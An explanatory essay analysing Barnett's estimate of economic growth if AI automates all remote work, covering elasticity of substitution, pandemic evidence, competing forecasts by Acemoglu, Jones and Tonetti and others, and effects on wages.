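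Automating British textiles, by contrast, raised total output a great deal, because the industry grew in importance as it became more productive. Power looms and spinning machines made cloth much cheaper during the Industrial Revolution, and people bought so much more of it that textiles became one of the country's main industries.

Barnett uses these two histories to explain the elasticity of substitution. Suppose remote work becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to other work. If the elasticity is 0.5, employers use about 5 per cent more remote work relative to other work, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it, as happened with farming. If the elasticity is 2, they use about 20 per cent more and spend a larger share on it, as happened with textiles. If the elasticity is 1, the increase in use offsets the lower price, and the share stays the same.

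### The formula

Barnett uses a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = *A*[*aR*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*N*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ

- *Y* is the economy's total output.
- *R* is the amount of remote work, whether people or AI do it.
- *N* is the amount of non-remote work.
- *a* is the weight of remote work in production, which Barnett sets at 0.34.
- *A* is the general level of technology, which stays the same here.
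- *r* sets how easily the two kinds of work replace each other. The elasticity is 1 / (1 − *r*).

Automation enters the formula as an increase in *R*. Barnett considers increases of 100 to 1,000 times, which would require billions of AI workers. Barnett also assumes that about half of the people who lose remote jobs move to non-remote ones. Out of every 100 workers, 34 do remote work at the start and 66 do non-remote work. If 17 of the 34 move, non-remote work rises from 66 to 83, a factor of 1.26.

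The calculation is easiest at an elasticity of 0.5, where *r* is −1. With *A*, *R*, *N* and *Y* all set to 1 at the start, a hundredfold increase in remote work gives

*Y* = 1 / (0.34 / 100 + 0.66 / 1.26) = 1.9.

The first term is now close to zero, so adding more remote work hardly raises output. Even an infinite amount would multiply output by only 1.91. Output also has a limit at any other elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks "weak links" because they limit total output however much the economy produces of everything else.

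At an elasticity of 10, remote work can replace almost any other work, and output depends almost entirely on the total number of workers. The table shows results for Barnett's two cases and for an elasticity of 1. Except in the third column, it assumes a hundredfold increase in remote work.

| Elasticity | Output, remote work × 100 | Output, remote work × 1,000 | Remote work's share of income (34% at the start) | Value of one more hour of remote work, if worth $50 today |
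|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 0.6% | 2 cents |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times | 34% | $2.80 |
| 10 | 31 times | About 300 times | 96% | $45 |

These results are consistent with Barnett's published conclusions, though those are more restrained than the formula at the high end. Barnett thinks output would very likely more than double and would probably grow tenfold, and doesn't rule out a hundredfold increase.

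The last column shows that at an elasticity as high as 10, employers would still pay $45 for one more hour of bookkeeping, programming or design even if the United States had a hundred times as much of it as now. That is hard to believe if AI only does more of today's remote work, but easier to believe if billions of AI workers also do things that hardly anyone pays for now, such as designing a house for each family or researching diseases that affect only a few hundred people.

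The cautious case would be better for people in manual jobs. If employers pay each kind of work what it adds to output, as the formula implies, a bricklayer's pay rises by a factor of 2.3 at an elasticity of 0.5 but only 1.4 at an elasticity of 10. Pay rises more at the low elasticity because non-remote work is then the scarce part of production. At a high elasticity, nearly all the gains go to whoever owns the AI.

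### How much the other inputs matter

The assumption that half of displaced workers find non-remote jobs makes little difference at an elasticity of 10, where output rises about 31 times even if none do. It matters more at an elasticity of 0.5, where output rises 1.5 times if none do and 2.3 times if all do.

Half may be too high an estimate of the share of displaced remote workers who would move to other kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues find that between 2010 and 2019, only 19 per cent of unemployed people from office, sales, managerial and professional occupations who found work took a job outside those occupations. For managers and professionals alone, the figure was about 10 per cent. If 19 per cent of displaced remote workers moved, output would rise 1.7 times in the cautious case. But the people Korinek and colleagues studied could still find another office job. If AI did all remote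 work, many more would have to try something else, although they would also compete with one another for the same openings.

The weight of 0.34 is probably too low, because it counts every task as equally valuable. Dingel and Neiman's upper estimate is that remote jobs make up 37 per cent of jobs but 46 per cent of wages. With those figures instead of 0.34, the increase in output goes from 1.9 to 2.4 times in the cautious case and from 31 to 43 times in the optimistic one. These changes are small compared with the effect of the elasticity.

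### What the pandemic showed

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from 2020, when about a third of US workers suddenly began working from home. Output fell by only about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. Part of that fall came from millions of people who stopped working altogether, so the move to remote work may have reduced output very little. This surprised Barnett because economists often explain big cities by the advantages of working face to face.

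Barnett argues that such a sudden change should have done much more damage if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the production function to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9. Barnett warns that the exact figure should be taken "with a huge grain of salt" but thinks the data support a value well above 1.

Eberly and Haskel (2026), in *"Potential Capital", Working from Home and Economic Resilience*, estimate that working from home roughly halved the fall in US output in the second quarter of 2020, to 8.2 log points (for changes of this size, a log point is close to a percentage point). Across 13 rich countries, output fell by 12 log points and would have fallen by 21 if people could have worked only at their workplaces.

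But these findings are about where people work, whereas Barnett's formula is about what kind of work they do. An accountant who began working from home in April 2020 still did the same accounts. That shows accounting can be done remotely, but not that more accounting can make up for less bricklaying, which is what a high elasticity in the formula requires.

The same problem affects two direct estimates of how well working from home replaces working on site. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2020), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences*, estimated an elasticity of 3.6 between days at home and days at the office (95 per cent confidence interval 1.002 to 6.105), but they studied only occupations that people can do from home. Eberly, Haskel and Mizen (2021), in an earlier version of *"Potential Capital", Working From Home, and Economic Resilience*, also found an elasticity above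 1 between home and workplace tasks. According to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *'At-Home Capital' Attenuated COVID-Related Output Losses* (2022), they used British industry data and found that home tasks were very good substitutes in "a number of industries", a narrower claim than Barnett needs.

Barnett's critics also object that the tasks that went remote were the ones best suited to it. The restaurants and theatres that closed are better evidence about non-remote work, since video conferencing did not replace what they sold. In *Why didn't economic output fall even further during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Eberly, Haskel and Mizen found that industries that had already invested heavily in computers and communications moved a larger share of their staff home. An estimate based on the tasks that went remote will therefore be too high for other tasks.

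Working from home also became more productive during the pandemic, partly because video calls are more useful when everyone has the software and knows how to use it. Davis and colleagues calculate that, for days worked at home to quadruple permanently, the productivity of home work relative to office work would have to rise by 48 per cent for less skilled workers and 82 per cent for highly skilled ones. If it rose by close to that much, some of the economy's resilience came from better technology rather than a high elasticity.

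The critics also point to government support. The Hamilton Project's *11 facts on the economic recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic* cites an estimate that a package like the American Rescue Plan, the large relief law of 2021, would raise output by 4 per cent that year. Support on this scale could make the elasticity look higher than it was, because it kept output up for reasons unrelated to remote work. But it mostly gave people money to spend and couldn't replace their work. Without it, output might have fallen further because customers had less money, and that further fall wouldn't have shown that remote work was a poor substitute. The objection about which tasks moved is more damaging.

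Barnett offers another explanation of the 2020 figures, in which the elasticity is ordinary but far more than a third of work can be done remotely, and people had gone to the office only because it made them slightly more productive. Some later evidence fits this. *Measuring work from home* finds that Americans aged 20 to 64 still did a quarter of their paid workdays at home in 2025, when nobody was forcing them to.

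The choice between the two explanations affects the tenfold figure, though Barnett says it hardly matters because automating remote work would have a very large effect either way. If 60 per cent of work is remote and the elasticity is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in remote work raises output 4.3-fold. That would still transform the economy, but it is well short of tenfold, and adding more AI workers would barely raise output further.

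### Skilled and unskilled workers

Barnett's other evidence comes from studies of how easily skilled workers, usually graduates, can replace unskilled ones. Economists study this because it helps to explain the wage gap between the two groups. Barnett treats skilled work as a rough stand-in for remote work and cites a review of 682 estimates, most of them between 1 and 3. After the reviewers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour certain results, the figure was about 4.

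The published version of that review, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), gives a mean elasticity of 4 and a lower bound of 2. But the same four economists had reached the opposite conclusion in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (2021), which used 729 estimates from 76 studies and put the US elasticity at 0.6 to 0.9.

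The two versions disagree about which way publication bias distorts the estimates. Most studies measure how the wage gap changes with the supply of skilled workers, which gives the inverse of the elasticity, or 1 divided by it. If the data on wages and workers are inaccurate, the estimated inverse is too close to zero, and the elasticity looks too high. In 2021 Havranek and colleagues thought publication bias also pushed the elasticity up, because researchers were reluctant to report elasticities that were negative or close to zero. By 2024 they had concluded that researchers favour large inverses, which make the elasticity look too low, and that this bias is larger than the error from inaccurate data.

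The 2024 version deserves more weight because it went through a journal's review. But the true value is far from settled, since the same team's estimate moved from below 1 to 4 when they changed their method.

Skilled work is also an imperfect stand-in for remote work. Surgeons and dentists are highly skilled but can't work from home, while many call-centre workers can. More importantly, part of the measured elasticity reflects graduates who can't find office jobs and wait tables or drive vans instead. Havranek and colleagues mention this in their 2021 version as one way skilled workers replace unskilled ones. AI that exists only on a computer can't take those jobs, so the elasticity between AI and non-remote workers should be lower than the one between graduates and everyone else.

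The table shows what each estimate would imply if it applied to remote and non-remote work, again assuming that remote work increases a hundredfold and half of the displaced workers move.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Food and other goods (Barnett's cautious case) | 0.5 | 1.9 times |
| Skilled and unskilled workers, 2021 version | 0.6 to 0.9 | 2.3 to 4.4 times |
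| Skilled and unskilled workers, the value economists usually assume | 1.5 | 12 times |
| Days at home and days at the office | 3.6 | 25 times |
| Skilled and unskilled workers, 2024 version | 4 | 26 times |
| Barnett's fit to US data since 2008 | 12.9 | 32 times |

Output grows more than tenfold once the elasticity exceeds about 1.35. Barnett's optimistic conclusion therefore doesn't depend on an elasticity near 10, and showing that the true value is 3 instead of 12.9 would hardly change the result. To bring the estimate down to a doubling or tripling, critics would have to show that the elasticity is below 1, or would fall below 1 as the number of AI workers grew.

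### Is 0.5 really the cautious case?

Barnett chose 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound based on food, which is especially hard to substitute. For example, a starving person has little use for a refrigerator. Even so, studies often set the elasticity between food and other goods at around 0.5, because as people get richer, they buy better food as well as more of other things.

That figure describes how consumers shop, not how businesses combine different kinds of work, and it is more an assumption in economists' models than a measurement. Some studies of what businesses buy from one another find values much closer to zero. A car maker that is short of steel can't use extra advertising instead.

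Economists who study automation often use Barnett's pessimistic value as their standard assumption. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 in all their scenarios, including the most extreme. They trace this value to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value.

The increase in output shrinks quickly as the elasticity falls below 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.25, output can rise to only 1.4 times its original level, however many AI workers there are. As the elasticity approaches zero, the increase falls to 26 per cent, all of it from displaced workers who move to non-remote jobs.

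However, broad categories of work are easier to substitute for one another than the tasks within one business, because customers can change what they buy. A restaurant can't replace its cook with remote work, but its customers can spend less on eating out and more on films, games or online courses. The very low figures for individual tasks or materials therefore don't carry over directly to remote work as a whole. An elasticity near zero for the whole economy seems too pessimistic, while 0.5 is a reasonable possibility.

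### Why a high elasticity might not last

Barnett's formula keeps the elasticity the same however much remote work there is. In a real economy, the elasticity could start very high and then collapse, and past data wouldn't reveal this in advance.

An invented economy with two industries shows how. In insurance, remote work accounts for 75 cents of every dollar of costs, and other work, such as inspecting damaged buildings, accounts for 25. In restaurants, remote work accounts for 10 cents and other work for 90. Neither industry can change these proportions, but customers readily switch from one industry to the other if prices change. Insurance makes up 37 per cent of the economy, so remote work accounts for 34 per cent of all costs, as in Barnett's calculation.

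When remote work becomes plentiful, insurance gets cheaper and expands, while restaurants shrink and their staff become building inspectors. For a while, each extra dollar's worth of remote work adds a full dollar to output. Remote work therefore seems to be a perfect substitute for other work, even though no business has replaced any of its non-remote work.

This stops when remote work has grown nearly sixfold. By then the restaurants have closed and every non-remote worker is in insurance. Starting with $66 of non-remote work for every $100 of output, the economy can produce at most $66 / 0.25, or $264, however many AI workers it adds. If half of the displaced remote workers also become inspectors, the limit rises to $332.

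An economist who had studied this economy before automation would have found an extremely high elasticity. With that elasticity and a hundredfold increase in remote work, Barnett's formula predicts about 35 times the original output. The actual increase is 3.3 times.

The example exaggerates how easily customers switch and how rigid businesses are. Insurers would look for ways to need fewer inspectors, perhaps by having customers film the damage themselves, and each improvement would raise the limit. Still, a high elasticity estimated from the pandemic or from the growing supply of graduates is weak evidence about the effects of the hundredfold increase that Barnett considers. The pandemic roughly quadrupled working from home, and the supply of graduates has grown over decades, but neither increase comes close to a hundredfold.

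### How fast the economy would grow

The formula compares the size of the economy before and after automation, but doesn't give the time between them. Barnett uses ten years as an illustration. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 per cent a year, because the tenth root of 2 is about 1.07. Growing tenfold in that time means about 26 per cent a year, because the tenth root of 10 is about 1.26. Korinek and colleagues assume that the US economy would grow by about 2 per cent a year without AI.

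| Total increase in output | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15% a year | 7% a year | 4% a year |
| 10 times | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |
| 31 times | 99% a year | 41% a year | 19% a year |

If employers took twenty years to reorganise around AI, a doubling of the US economy over that time would look like unusually good growth, but a tenfold increase would still be unprecedented in the country's history.

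### What the computing power would cost

Barnett's calculation treats AI workers as free. The United States has about 160 million workers. If 34 per cent of their work is remote, that is the work of about 55 million full-time remote workers, so a hundredfold increase would take the equivalent of 5.5 billion.

In a footnote, Barnett estimates the hardware needed for an even larger workforce of ten billion AIs. If each needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second, running all of them day and night would take about 250 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, working at full efficiency. Barnett thinks the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s.

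An AI that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so 1.3 billion AIs could supply the hundredfold increase. They would need about 33 million of these chips. If each chip and its share of the data centre cost $40,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $1.3 trillion, which the US could afford, since its output was $20.9 trillion a year before the pandemic. But the amount of computation each AI needs is a guess, and if AI that can do any remote job needs ten times as much, the total would be $13 trillion. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the AI boom has already doubled computing infrastructure's share of US output.

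A shortage of chips would lower the optimistic estimate much more than the cautious one. If there were only enough chips for a tenfold increase in remote work, output would grow 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, almost as much as with a hundredfold increase. At an elasticity of 10, output would grow 4-fold, compared with 31-fold with a hundredfold increase.

Running costs also limit how many AI workers companies would use. At an elasticity of 0.5, an extra hour of remote work worth $50 today would be worth only 2 cents after a hundredfold increase in remote work, so companies would use that many AI workers only if they cost less than 2 cents an hour. At $1 an hour, companies would stop at about 13 times today's amount of remote work, and output would still rise to 1.8 times its current level.

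### Machines, buildings and land

The formula includes only labour. An economy that produces 31 times as much would presumably also need more lorries, factories, power stations and houses, which take years to build. Suppose labour, including AI workers, receives 60 per cent of income, the share Korinek and colleagues use for the United States, and all other inputs stay at their current levels. If the elasticity between labour and those other inputs is 1, the increase in output is the formula's result raised to the power of 0.6. The 31-fold increase becomes 8-fold, and the 1.9-fold increase becomes 1.5-fold.

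Those lower figures describe the economy before investment catches up. Higher output would pay for more machines and buildings, and AI could help design them, but people would still have to do most of the construction until robots improved. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), includes investment, the cost of computing power and the cost of adjusting quickly.

Barnett also leaves out the possibility that some of the AI workers could do research and improve technology, which could make the increase larger. The formula assumes that technology stays the same and that doubling every kind of work doubles output. If AI research improved the technology, output would grow by more than the formula predicts.

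## What could hold growth back or speed it up?

Barnett's estimates of a doubling or a tenfold increase fall between two more extreme ones. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, expects AI to add about 1.5 per cent to US output over ten years. At the other extreme, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy whose growth accelerates towards infinity within six years.

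Economists on both sides treat the economy as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. They disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how much the remaining tasks will limit output, and whether the extra output will pay for more AI.

### Acemoglu's 5 per cent

In an estimate first published in 2024, Acemoglu expects that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 per cent of US work. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he thinks employers will automate only a quarter of that work within ten years, or 5 per cent of all work.

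The last step is the saving on each task. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain at 0.71 per cent over ten years. That implies an average saving of about 14 per cent on each automated task, since 0.05 × 0.14 is 0.007. The estimate for output, 1.5 per cent, is higher, presumably because companies also invest more when productivity rises.

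Acemoglu stood by the estimate in a 2026 essay. According to Inc. Russia, he concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but says few applications are yet both easy for companies to adopt and able to change how they produce things. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that he also calls the figure "no more than a guesstimate".

His example of the difficulty is Dragon, a speech-recognition program he has used since 1997. One version is advertised as 99 per cent accurate, but he still has to reread every email. The national statistics so far are consistent with his view. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity growth is still small, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

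Critics usually object that Acemoglu assumes AI will stay limited to easy tasks. He calls a task easy if success is simple to measure and the steps towards it are clear, as with working out a tax return. Diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person counts as hard. The economist Anton Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and assumes AI will keep mastering harder tasks. In his scenarios, growth reaches 18 per cent a year, which would multiply output about fivefold in ten years.

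AI's ability affects all three numbers in Acemoglu's multiplication. An AI that can do harder work can take on more tasks, and employers will adopt it sooner. It will also save more on each task because people have less to correct. The first row below uses Acemoglu's figures, with the implied saving of 14 per cent. The other rows replace these figures one at a time with ones that would suit a drop-in remote worker. The 34 per cent is Barnett's share of remote tasks, and the other replacements are invented.

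| Share of work AI could do | Share of that automated in ten years | Saving per task | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 34% | 25% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 34% | 50% | 14% | 2.4% |
| 34% | 50% | 90% | 15% |

The saving per task makes the biggest difference. A saving of 14 per cent is plausible for an assistant whose work people have to check, but far too low for an AI that does the whole task for a few cents. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a reasonable forecast if AI remains an assistant. It doesn't show what would happen if AI could do all remote work, because he doesn't expect that within the ten years it covers.

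MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs. They expect AI to add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1.

### What if 30 per cent of costs disappeared?

Acemoglu's multiplication works for small changes. When a large share of work becomes almost free, the gain also depends on how much the economy still needs the remaining work.

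Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and AI starts doing $30 of the work for nothing. If each unit still needs the other $70 of work, then $100 now pays for 1.43 units, and output rises by at most 43 per cent. Reaching 43 per cent requires everyone who did the automated work to switch to the remaining work. If none of them can, no more of the remaining work gets done and output doesn't rise.

The gain is larger if businesses or their customers can use more of the free work and less of the rest. Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for this. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become free, and nobody changes jobs, output is multiplied by

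1 / (1 − *s*), raised to the power σ / (1 − σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and is below 1. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the power becomes 1 / (1 − σ). For 30 per cent of costs, the formula gives these gains:

| Elasticity | Nobody changes jobs | All displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 104% |
| 0.75 | 192% | 316% |

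The 43 per cent ceiling applies only if each unit of output needs a fixed amount of the remaining work. If the elasticity of substitution between that work and the work AI can do is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

Using an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18 per cent. Barnett's cautious case gives a rise of 91 per cent for a similar share of work, because it uses an elasticity of 0.5 and assumes that half of the displaced workers move.

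### Growth with weak links

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computing as an example of how weak links limit growth. Today's pocket devices have about 100 million times as many transistors as they would have had in the early 1970s. Yet, as with farming, falling prices have kept computing's share of national income small, at less than 5 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti also test the idea on US history. They estimate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if private businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. This suggests that most growth came from giving machines tasks that people used to do, rather than from improving machines that kept doing the same tasks.

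This estimate relies on data from ChatGPT. Nobody has records of when businesses automated each task, so Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks and estimate how far each one was automated over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic". The result also depends on the elasticity. At 0.1, for example, the lost growth falls to 57 per cent.

They then let automation speed up research, so that new ideas lead to more automation, and run the model forward in two versions:

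- If machines keep improving at their past pace across private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040, by Jones's updated figures from May. In the March version of the paper, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Even in the second version, which is meant as an extreme, the growth explosion takes about forty years from the model's start in 2020. The explosion never comes if some essential tasks always need people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, automating 95 per cent of tasks with infinite productivity multiplies output by only about 3.6. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 per cent.

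In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the blogger Dominic Coey says he thinks economists expect less growth than AI optimists do largely because they regard weak links as a serious constraint. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but over thirty years rather than five.

### When machines can build more machines

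Extra investment normally has a diminishing effect, because each new machine needs someone to work with it. Giving each employee a second computer, for example, adds less than giving them the first. If machines could do all the work, including building and repairing other machines, this limit would disappear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models of such an economy and finds that fully automating production would have a dramatic effect even if AI did no research.

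The growth rate in such an economy would depend on how much people reinvest and how much each machine produces. As a starting point, Jones and Tonetti's model has $2.50 of machines and buildings for every dollar of yearly output. People reinvest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the machines and buildings wear out each year. If output depended only on this capital, it would grow by

0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 3 per cent a year.

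That is hardly faster than today. Full automation causes rapid growth only if something else changes too. If people reinvested 40 per cent of output, growth would be 11 per cent a year. If each machine also produced twice as much, it would be 27 per cent. People would probably want to reinvest more, because a shortage of workers would no longer make new machines less valuable. If research keeps improving the machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

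Workers supply part of the savings that fund this investment, and automation may reduce their wages. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without workers' savings, a point they call "breakaway".

For example, suppose an economy produces $100, and further automation costs $18 a year. Workers earn $60 and save 10 per cent of it, while owners earn $40 and save 35 per cent. The owners save only $14, so automation still depends partly on workers' savings. If workers' income falls to $45 and owners' income rises to $55, the owners save about $19 and can pay for the automation themselves. Edhan and Hellman find that such a shift can move automation closer to breakaway even when total output falls, as long as enough income goes to the owners.

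### GATE, link by link

Epoch AI's model *GATE* connects AI development to this kind of investment in four steps.

1. Investment buys computing power. Some of the money goes into chips, chip factories and data centres, and some into research on better hardware and algorithms. Both increase effective compute.

2. Computing power automates tasks. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More compute for running it provides more digital workers to do them.

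3. Automation raises output. The digital workers produce alongside people, machines and buildings. Displaced people either all move to tasks that AI can't do yet or all leave the labour force, depending on which version the user chooses.

4. Output pays for more investment. A larger economy can spend more on AI without consuming less, and the loop starts again.

Whether the loop makes growth accelerate depends on how much further investment each increase in investment produces. Suppose 10 per cent more investment leads to 20 per cent more effective compute, which raises output by 2 per cent. If investment rises in line with output, the second round adds 2 per cent to investment, a fifth of the first increase. The rounds keep getting smaller, and investment ends up 12.5 per cent higher in total. But if the first round raised output by more than 10 per cent, each round would be larger than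 the one before.

Epoch AI built GATE to let people test different assumptions, and the results depend heavily on those assumptions. Users can limit modeled growth by energy supply, heat from computers, or a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

Some of GATE's simplifications make its growth estimates higher. In the basic version, an imaginary planner knows how AI will develop and invests whatever makes people best off over time. Real companies don't know whether a trillion dollars of chips will pay off, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to moderate investment. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data. But it leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI too, which makes its growth estimates too low.

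The most important limitation here is that GATE doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones. In GATE, AI automates a growing share of all tasks as computing power increases. In reality, AI might automate all remote tasks, and then automation might stall for years because robots aren't good enough. A GATE simulation in which AI automates half of all tasks therefore isn't a forecast of what happens when AI can do all remote work.

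### When can research make growth explode?

Past inventions such as electricity made economies richer, but growth eventually returned to its usual rate. AI could keep growth above that rate if it does the research itself, because a company can add AI researchers by buying more chips, while the number of human researchers depends on population.

Davidson and colleagues study when this would make growth accelerate without limit. Research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, but two feedback loops counteract this. In the technological loop, progress in one field helps research in others. Better chips, for instance, let companies run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth accelerates without limit if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty.

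Together, the two loops can make growth accelerate even if neither could alone. Suppose that each doubling of technology requires twice as much research as the last. After each doubling, better AI multiplies research effort by 1.5, and more funding from a richer economy multiplies it by 1.5 again. With only one loop, effort grows by less than the research required, so each doubling takes a third longer than the one before. With both, effort is multiplied by 2.25, so each doubling takes 11 per cent less time.

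If the first doubling takes three years, an unlimited number of doublings then fits into 27 years. If the two loops together tripled research effort each time, it would take only nine. The condition therefore determines whether growth explodes in the model, but not how soon. (No real economy can grow infinitely large, so something the model leaves out, such as the supply of energy, would eventually stop it.)

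In the simulation with the six-year result, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other fields. They base the simulation on recent trends in AI.

Bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Suppose people still do tasks that used to account for 30 per cent of research costs, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If nobody changes jobs, AI can then raise research output at most 3.3-fold, however good it is at everything else. If the share of tasks left to people halves within a year, the limit rises to 6.7-fold, and if it halves again the next year, to 13-fold. Research stalls only if some tasks stay out of AI's reach.

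Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar threshold. They calculate a number, Φ, for how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It can be approximated as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43*x*) / 3%,

where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The threshold is therefore about 1.75 per cent a year. The version based on past private business starts at 1.7 per cent, just below it, and the version based on computers starts at 4 per cent.

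In both papers, growth can explode despite weak links, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about how fast automation will go. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on decades of automation by ordinary machines, and even their fast version doesn't allow for AI that learns many tasks at once. Davidson and colleagues base theirs on a few years of AI progress, which may not continue or may not carry over to other fields.

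### Doubts about the research loop

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test of whether software research alone could lead to explosive progress. The returns to research seem high enough for this if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the effort spent on improving them. The article argues that the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could still delay a singularity.

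AI could also change what companies choose to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI first encourages firms to try more ambitious ideas by making distant fields easier to combine. But AI also helps their competitors, so each new product has less time to earn money before a better one replaces it. Once AI does enough of the research, firms may turn to smaller, safer improvements. Innovations still come more often, so technology may progress faster overall, but progress could slow if the improvements become too small.

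They also cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that the range of topics shrank by almost 5 per cent. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the extra papers, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. In May, AI Frontiers found no clear rise in US patents per researcher and no shortening of the time it takes to approve a drug. AI's mathematical results since then give the optimists more support, but they are weaker evidence about fields that depend on laboratory work or clinical trials, because proofs need neither.

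### If AI automates only remote work

An economy in which AI does all remote work but no physical work would have some of these feedback loops and not others. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating AI progress by itself:

| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough alone |
|---|---|
| AI improves software | About 50% |
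| AI improves chip technology | About 65% |
| AI increases chip production | About 80% |

The loop with the lowest chance is the only one that could run almost entirely on computers. Better chip technology requires experiments in real factories, and higher production requires new factories, machines and power stations, which people would still have to build. (Forethought's estimates draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support for that paper.)

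Jones and Tonetti's threshold, about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks automated each year, gives a rough idea of how growth might develop. If AI took over the remote 34 per cent of tasks in ten years, it would automate about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, the same pace as in their computer version. Growth could then speed up a great deal for a while. After ten years no remote tasks would be left, and the pace would depend on robots. If robots automated tasks more slowly than the threshold, the economy would be much richer but growth would not explode.

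How long AI remains limited to remote work is therefore one of the most important questions for growth, and estimates differ by at least a decade. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. It argues that robots' software can already learn well enough, and that they now need mostly ordinary hardware engineering and more training. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, and thinks the elasticity will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. It also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

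Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some physical work for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones also mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

The date of 2030 seems too early for the whole economy, even if the first capable robot arrives by then. Replacing much of physical work would take hundreds of millions of robots, and people would have to build the first factories for them. AI could shorten the design work, and former office workers could help with construction. But a new power station would still take years to build, and a new drug would still need trials in patients. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to limit growth after robots have replaced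 human labour.

### Wages when computers can do the essential work

If AI and robots eventually did all the work that growth depends on, the economy could become far larger while workers received almost none of the income. Edhan and Hellman describe a 2025 paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which workers' share of income approaches zero as computing power grows and machines can do more of the valuable work.

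Wages can rise even if labour's share of income shrinks. If the economy grew tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 to 12 per cent, workers' total income would double. If the share fell to 3 per cent instead, their income would halve.

Competition from AI would also limit what each worker could earn. A firm won't pay an accountant $50 an hour if an equally good AI costs $5, unless its clients will pay more to deal with a person. Scarce chips would protect wages for a while by keeping AI expensive, but as chips became plentiful, the limit on wages would fall for any work that AI does as well as people.

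Pay in the remaining human jobs could still rise. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a person keeps a job as long as at least one essential part needs a human. When automation is nearly complete, total wages can fall because few such jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. More AI lowers workers' total income if it is a close substitute for people, but raises it if it is a poor substitute.

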